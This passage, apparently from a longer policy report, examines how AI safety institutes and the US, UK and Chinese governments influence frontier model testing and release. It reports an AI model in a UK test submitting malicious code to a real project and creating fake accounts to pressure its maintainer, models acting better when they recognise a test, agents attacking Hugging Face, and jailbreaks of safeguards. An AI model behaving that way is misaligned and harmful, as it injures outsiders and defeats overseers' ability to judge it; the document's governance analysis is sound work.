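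AISI's totals have the same weakness. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the 2025–26 accounts of AISI's parent department, report that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. The total does not show how many were minor and how many offered a way past every safeguard, or whether the developer fixed each one or accepted it.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives a more useful measure, the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. AISI found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one that worked for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

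The institutes probably contributed to this improvement, because they were reporting such flaws to developers in the same period. It is unclear how much they contributed, because the developers were also spending heavily on the same safeguards, partly to meet their own safety frameworks, which required stronger protection for more capable models. A fair estimate would need a comparison with similar models whose makers had no help from an institute, but those makers probably also care less about safeguards.

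The same figures suggest that testing will have to take longer. Two experts who each work 40 hours a week can easily find a flaw that takes seven hours of effort to uncover. If the effort required rises another 40-fold, to 280 hours, the same two people need three and a half weeks. A developer that kept to a one-week test would then get a clean result more often, with the flaw still there. Better safeguards therefore make a short test less informative, and an institute whose testing time never grows will gradually lose influence even if no one cuts its access.

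The evidence that institutes influence release dates is much weaker. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes an attack by AISI that got past all of the model's protections. OpenAI was still working on a fix when it released the model and the card. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and lost their account first. That may have been reasonable, since a single difficult attack does not make a product too dangerous to sell. Still, a serious finding from a government institute did not by itself delay the launch. Neither of the September 2025 accounts attributes a postponed release to an institute.

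A developer could still have planned time for the institutes' tests. If it leaves three weeks for outside testing when it sets a launch date, the tests have delayed the release by up to three weeks, even though the launch happens on schedule.

The effect on access, the first step, is clearer. Before 2023, no government body had a routine way to examine the strongest models before their public release. Developers had their own reasons to cooperate, including a wish to avoid stricter laws, but they also needed government testers to cooperate with, and the institutes provided them. The institutes also employ people with security clearances who know about weapons and cyberattacks, and companies cannot easily hire people with that knowledge.

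### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, one of AISI's tests affected people outside the institute. AISI was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI published its findings in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and says that no harm resulted.

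AISI then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had done this. In some replays, AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This checked the most reassuring explanation, that the model thought the project was part of an exercise. The attack rate did not fall. Yet when AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

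That gap between answers and actions is a good argument for the kind of testing AISI does. A developer that only asked its model about right and wrong would have got reassuring answers. AISI found the problem by giving the model tools, a goal and an opportunity. A purely artificial setting might also have hidden the problem, because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is in a simulation.

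The incident also exposed a risk to outsiders that supporters of testing had given less weight. The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government experiment. An institute that tests dangerous abilities with safeguards off needs containment at least as good as the developer's, and somebody outside the institute should check it. This matters more if testing becomes compulsory, because a company that has to hand over a model without its safeguards can reasonably ask how the state will contain it and who will pay if it escapes.

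The incident led Anthropic to publish its own study in October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". An effect on training is harder to establish. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but Anthropic may have trained them differently for its own reasons. They also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the drop in attacks may come from models recognising a test and behaving better during it. This will make it increasingly hard for institutes to find out how models behave in ordinary use.

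### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026, AISI needed more than a developer's consent to test new models. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, dating its return from a Telegraph report on 11 October. Their figure matches the gap between the two news reports, so the interruption may have started before it became public.

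Narayan confirmed the outcome to Parliament on 12 October. British officials had spent several weeks in talks with developers and the US government, some of them at a gathering the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. AISI was by then testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The interruption lasted only 17 days, but that could easily be the whole period between finishing a model and launching it. It also showed that AISI's access can end even when both AISI and the developer still want it to continue. American companies have much more to lose by annoying the White House than by disappointing a British institute. The British government got the access back through diplomacy, and it would have to do so again if Washington made a similar request.

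An institute that depends on goodwill might also soften its criticism to keep its access. AISI's conduct in the following weeks is some evidence against this. In October it published an unflattering account of an Anthropic model and of its own test. On 29 November its directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs on 30 November (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's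 AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

This letter is a different route to influence. AISI cannot stop a release, but it can tell a prime minister what it has learned from testing, and a prime minister can propose laws and treaties. Burnham told MPs that his speech on AI that day had come partly from the institute and partly from talks with the developers.

### CAISI stops publishing

In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told CAISI, the US centre, to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that the Journal relied on several people familiar with the matter. An executive order on government access to frontier models came out the same month. The Associated Press (AP) confirmed in November that CAISI had stopped publishing,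 and that Congress had begun asking why in August. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, and the evidence that the administration told it to stop still comes from anonymous accounts.

CAISI's access was growing at the time. A month earlier, Digitimes, which carried Hsiao's article, had reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the US government early access to unreleased models. CAISI could therefore learn about more companies' products, even though the public was learning about fewer.

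Institutes have good reasons to keep findings private. A detailed report on a model's ability to attack computer networks may help attackers, and a developer will share more with an institute that keeps its secrets. Private reports can also lead to repairs, as they did with ChatGPT Agent two months before OpenAI described the case publicly. But customers, journalists and rivals can't press a developer to act on a finding they haven't seen, so a developer that rejects a private finding risks much less.

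A ban on publication does the most harm for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An institute can test these without permission. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it had downloaded and run itself. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI was unlikely to be able to arrange a confidential fix with DeepSeek, and copies of the model were already in circulation. Its main option was to warn people who might use the model, which an institute can't do under a ban on publication.

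CAISI has also had little stability. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute now also runs the centre. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, which would give CAISI more influence over developers but less freedom to disclose its findings.

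Outsiders cannot fully examine the rules for government testing either. The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

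Britain has kept more of its results public, though its MPs have wanted more. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee asked the institute to name the models it had tested, summarise the results and disclose whether it had asked for changes. Publishing this information, along with what each developer did in response, would settle much of the uncertainty about the institute's influence. The institute could delay publishing each entry until the developer had fixed the flaw.

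### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

The summer's incidents strengthened the case for legal powers in Britain. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with AISI, among other matters. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), also mentions evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns.

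The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, praises AISI's work as "invaluable" but stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs write that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the company and the public body disagree about safety.

The committee lists ten gaps in British law, and several closely match the steps by which a body can influence a developer. A statutory right to obtain models would secure the access that AISI now gets by consent. Compulsory incident reports would force disclosure. A duty to produce safety evidence before release, together with a power to restrict or halt deployment, would let a public body delay a launch. Controls on training, containment and internal deployment would govern the decisions central to a developer's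 business. The other gaps concern definitions of acceptable risk, independent checks of safety claims, irreversible releases, liability, and whistleblower protection.

AISI has no way to make a company act on a finding. This is probably a larger gap than access, which gets most of the attention in the British debate. Apart from the 17 days in autumn 2026, AISI has usually been able to test the leading American developers' models. Even if it had held a statutory right to test GPT-5, OpenAI would still have been free to release the model with one repair unfinished. A right to test would add more if the law also required the developer to answer each serious finding in writing before launch, even if the company kept the final decision.

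The government has proposed something narrower. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as energy, health and water. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as allowing ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refuse.

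The two descriptions are compatible, since a clause with a modest purpose can confer wide powers. Smith explains that the clause would reach developers through their customers. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the government could treat the developer as a critical supplier. Most frontier developers probably have such a customer in Britain. But an unreleased model has no customers, so the power might be easier to use on a model already in service. The later regulations could determine whether it also covers a supplier's future models. A month after the government tabled the clause, the committee still listed the lack of statutory access as a gap.

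Smith objects to the procedure as well as the powers, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage at which Parliament could make substantial changes, leaving very little time for scrutiny. That is a fair complaint about a power that could extend to some of the most valuable companies in the world.

Her main worry is that developers will respond by keeping models out of Britain. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made the same argument on the BBC on 6 December. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him saying it would be "counterproductive" to take a legal step and lose access to frontier models as a result. He argued that no single country could solve the problem with its own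 law, since companies build the best models first in the United States and later in China. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he spoke after a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service.

Losing access would harm safety. Narayan told Parliament that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 participating departments. If a new model finds flaws that the old one missed, and attackers abroad can use it while British defenders cannot, a well-meant law could leave hospitals and ministries less safe for a time.

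Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so something else must have caused the 7%. The EU has the AI Act and several other digital laws, yet its figure was only four percentage points higher. If a British testing law had a similar effect, about four more releases in every hundred would arrive late or not at all.

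These percentages are a rough guide at best, because they count minor updates and flagship models equally, while Reynolds is worried about the flagships. A developer may also object more to handing over an unreleased model than to completing paperwork. And the EU is a much larger market than Britain, so a company has more reason to accept demanding rules there. Even so, the figures suggest that Reynolds' fear of losing access altogether is exaggerated, and that a modest rise in delays is more likely.

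The White House's request in September gives him a better argument. Suppose British law banned the sale of any frontier model that AISI had not tested, and Washington then asked American companies to keep their new models away from AISI. The companies could satisfy both governments only by staying out of the British market. Such a law would have given Britain no more access in those 17 days, and it might also have kept the models from British customers. The committee acknowledges that most of the companies building advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

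A weaker law could avoid much of this risk by requiring developers to report serious incidents and to tell the government what they did about each AISI finding, without requiring a test before sale. Developers that sell in Europe and California already have to report incidents there, so a British duty to do so should rarely keep them away. The law could also give Parliament evidence that MPs currently have no easy way to get from a company that does not want to share it. For example, on 4 December Anthropic declined to give the business committee an unredacted report by METR, a private evaluator, according to the reply in Byrne (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

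Ministers have not been consistent on whether to legislate. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for AI, including that independent experts should check whether developers are managing risks, possibly from inside the companies. Reynolds' remarks came six days later. The three positions are consistent only if the checks come from an international agreement, which Burnham hopes to reach when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Such an agreement would answer Reynolds' objection, because a developer could not avoid the tests by leaving one country. It would also need the consent of the United States, whose government had asked developers two months earlier to withhold their newest models from Britain's testers.

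## Government control over model releases in the United States and China

In June 2026 the US government held up the newest models from two American developers, using a legal order for Anthropic and a request for OpenAI. For more than a year before that, the Trump administration had left release decisions to the companies.

### The invitation of 2 June

Anthropic had given officials a reason to reconsider in April, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In Anthropic's tests, the model had found vulnerabilities in every operating system and every browser, according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, about 20 at first and later 150, many of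 which run critical infrastructure.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they can choose together with officials. The 30-day limit applies only to the period before those partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer.

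A draft from May allowed up to 90 days for this window, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or permits for new models. It also includes a routine clause preserving federal agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers. The voluntary framework did not exist yet, because officials had 60 days to design it.

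### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer Mythos model. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave only trusted Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. From then on, the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

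The letter came after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". The jailbreak got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account, given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

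Anthropic disputed this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), writing that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic later gave the same material to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

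Anthropic ran those tests itself, with a great deal of money at stake, but the government has publicly offered less evidence for its position. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he named CAISI, the government's testing centre. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two positions are compatible only if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall while the department was worried about this one gap.

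That fear had some basis. A list of a program's flaws is as useful to an intruder as to an owner who wants to fix them, and a model can't easily tell which of them is asking. If Fable 5 gave such lists to anyone who posed as the owner, a later user might get something much worse than Amazon did. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions unconfirmed, anonymous reports that officials worried about a China-linked group reaching Mythos this way. These concerns justified an urgent investigation, but they were a much weaker reason to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people before giving its maker any details in writing.

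### What Anthropic changed and promised

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to a new letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had made one technical change by then. It had worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier catches that technique over 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

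The order almost certainly caused this repair, or at least made it happen when it did. Anthropic had maintained throughout that the technique was harmless, so it would otherwise have had little reason to annoy programmers with a stricter filter. It is less clear whether the repair made anyone safer, because according to Anthropic's own evidence an attacker could have used a weaker model instead.

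Anthropic's commitments went beyond the repair. Lutnick's letter lists promises to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company failed to keep them. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and assign its own engineers to help with testing. It promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to provide computing power for government research.

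Anthropic had already cooperated with US testers for nearly two years when it made these commitments, which it describes as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The additional access counts as influence at the first step, but outsiders cannot yet tell how much access was added.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. An agreed scale would not have settled the argument in June, but both sides would have had to argue about the same measurements.

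For 18 days, the order also restricted who could use a model within Anthropic, because it covered foreign employees. Such internal restrictions belong to the fifth and deepest step of influence. The order separated staff by nationality rather than by what they were doing with the model, and Rozenshtein points out that such a control might bar the researchers needed to fix the flaw. The order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using Mythos 5 or training its successor.

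### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never issued one as broad as the Anthropic directive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note, calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

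Export law can also apply when nothing leaves the country. If an American company shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in California, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department used this rule to apply export controls to foreign nationals inside the United States.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the deemed-export theory strained. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but Fable 5 users get answers to their requests and never see the model's weights or code. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department also cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but its restriction applied to foreigners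 from every country.

The government could reply that access may still leak the technology, because foreign companies can send a model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train their own, a method called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

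Rozenshtein, who wrote before Bloomberg published the letter, was more willing to call the legal framework plausible. Weights fit the definition of technology best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect only the company's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology if they contain information needed to build controlled hacking tools, which would support a ban on those answers. To ban all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

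In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill is another argument against the department, because there would have been little need for it if the law already covered remote use.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for a judge to decide the question. The theory therefore remains untested in court, and BIS can use it again.

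### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was already discussing its next model, GPT-5.6, with the administration before the order to Anthropic. In late June the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

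Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the limited preview a "short-term step" taken at the government's request, and objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. The administration approved a wide launch on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI set it for 9 July.

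The government's request delayed the model's wide release by at most 13 days. OpenAI's objections suggest that it would otherwise have released the model widely on or near 26 June. But in the same post, OpenAI gives a second reason for a "phased release": tests cannot capture every way people might misuse a model with such an increase in ability. It might therefore have staggered the release to some extent anyway. The case is still good evidence of influence at the fourth step, because OpenAI said publicly that it was acting on a request it did not want to become normal, despite its interest in good relations with Washington.

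### Why a request can work like an order

OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models in one evening. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that any developer tempted to skip the voluntary process had now seen the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes that order as "voluntary in form".

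As a rough illustration of such a threat, suppose that agreeing to a government request means a certain delay of 13 days, as OpenAI had, and refusing risks a 19-day shutdown, as Fable 5 had. If every lost day costs the same, the developer should refuse unless it thinks the chance of a shutdown is above about two in three. But a day of shutdown costs more than a day of delay, because customers have already built the model into their work and may leave for a competitor. If it costs three times as much, the developer should agree once the chance exceeds 23%. The threat of prosecution and uncertainty about how long a shutdown would last lower that threshold further.

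The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use export controls to influence developers even if it might lose in court. A developer that thinks the controls don't cover its model could sue and win a year later, but the model would be obsolete by then. Legal uncertainty may therefore weaken BIS's influence only slightly.

The threat probably does not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI was already cooperating before 12 June and expected this to lead to a wide release within weeks. It also had an interest in helping to design the permanent process.

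### The dispute over deciding case by case

Officials can argue that this approach is faster than writing rules, which takes months. Within about ten weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, a second company had a model that officials considered similar. A public list of the abilities that worry the NSA could also help an attacker, which is a reason to keep the thresholds classified. Kessler told the House committee that he expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

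The first concern was that the government was treating Anthropic differently from its competitors. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Pete Hegseth, whose Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military contracts, celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens the suspicion that officials were merely punishing Anthropic, but does not remove it, because officials approached OpenAI quietly before its launch and sent Anthropic a letter only after its own.

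On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which evaluations supported the decision, whether other available models had the same abilities, whether the department had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the controls. A developer that wanted to avoid similar controls would need those answers. Kessler later confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications, had not needed to sign off on the letter.

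More than 100 security researchers also objected publicly that the ban was holding up legitimate defensive work, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Because nobody can recall downloaded weights, government restrictions work best on companies that keep their models on their own servers, where they can also monitor misuse.

Both developers asked for a more regular process. OpenAI wanted "a repeatable process". Anthropic had argued that applying the June standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", since nobody knows how to make a model immune to every jailbreak. But it supported a legal power to block unsafe models, as long as the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the letter arrived.

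The White House did not publish its August testing framework. Officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). By September a coalition of groups from left and right wanted it published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies that had read it were large ones, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the framework a "de facto" licensing system and asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That question matters because the White House asked in September for models to be withheld from AISI.

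The argument for secrecy applies to the test questions and perhaps to the exact threshold. The government could publish the deadlines, the name of the official who decides, and the way to appeal without helping an attacker, and after August it could no longer claim that it hadn't had time to write them down.

### The state laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

State legislatures have worked much more slowly and openly. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model, and they must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to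 give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that neither provision required it to report the break-in. The attorney general can seek fines under the law but cannot use it to keep a model off the market.

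New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

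The final RAISE Act is still stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. But the ban, which was removed before any developer had to comply with it, was the only part that would have let a state authority reach the fourth step.

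The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws. Neither the order nor the draft repeals SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because an executive order cannot cancel a state statute and the draft still has to become a bill and pass both chambers.

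The federal threat may still affect companies indirectly, by making states less willing to pass strict laws. A legislature that expects Congress to override its work has less reason to fight the industry over a demanding clause, and developers have a reason to prefer duties they already perform.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also used its long-standing authority over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate AI developers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the FTC had sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

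The FTC's power to act against deception applies to AI safety mainly through what companies tell the public. If a developer advertises a safeguard that its own engineers know to be broken, the FTC can call the advertisement deceptive without needing a law on AI. State laws that require companies to publish safety frameworks make this easier, because investigators can compare what a company published with what it did. The drawback is that cautious lawyers will advise companies to promise as little as the law allows and to word it vaguely.

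The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Its cases tend to end in a settlement that binds the company for many years, often 20, and the company can be fined for breaking it. Such a settlement could require specific safeguards or regular outside audits, which would reach the third step or beyond. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. So far, the only public evidence is of the demands themselves, which concern access.

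### China's registration system

A Chinese developer needs the state's agreement before it offers the public a generative AI service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. This rule comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. The developer assesses the service's security and files the results with the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The local branch reviews them and can test the model before the national office decides. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

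The Chinese tests are far more precise than anything in the American orders. They were set out in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has since given them more formal status. Under the 2024 document, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and reviewers who check a random sample of 1,000 answers must find at least 90% acceptable. The developer also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95% in a sample, and another 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse at most 5%. The last requirement stops a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything.

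Reviewers look for 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers breaches of "core socialist values", including content that undermines state power or national unity. The next three cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, and violations of people's rights, including privacy. The last covers inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical information.

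These rules also govern training. Developers should not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful under Chinese law. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek gives some evidence that such pressure affects what models learn. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models tested. CAISI ran downloaded copies, so a filter on DeepSeek's website cannot explain the result. Chinese-language training data could explain part of it, because censors had already shaped what people wrote online. Still, China's regulator has probably influenced training, the fifth step, more than any Western body has.

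China's registration system mostly serves a different purpose from Western safety policy. The registration tests do not measure whether a model can help make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control. Under the 2024 document, developers should pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people or copy themselves, but there is no test for these. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance, covers loss of control and misuse for weapons in more detail. The framework is guidance, and developers can register a service without proving that they follow it.

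The Interim Measures also have a gap similar to the one in the AI Act. They exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese developer can use a powerful model internally for months, or release its weights to users abroad, without registering it first. The system could still be useful for frontier safety. The CAC already has a legal requirement before launch and regular tests that developers are used to passing, so it could add questions about cyberattacks and weapons without creating a new institution.

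### Speed, legal certainty and depth

| Case | Speed | Legal certainty | Deepest step with public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Within hours | Low; no court has tested the theory | 4 for the withdrawal; 5 briefly, for foreign staff |
| Request on GPT-5.6 | Within days | No legal duty | 4, a delay of up to 13 days |
| SB 53 | In force three months after signing | High | 2, disclosure |
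| RAISE Act | About a year from signing to effect | High, apart from federal challenges | None yet |
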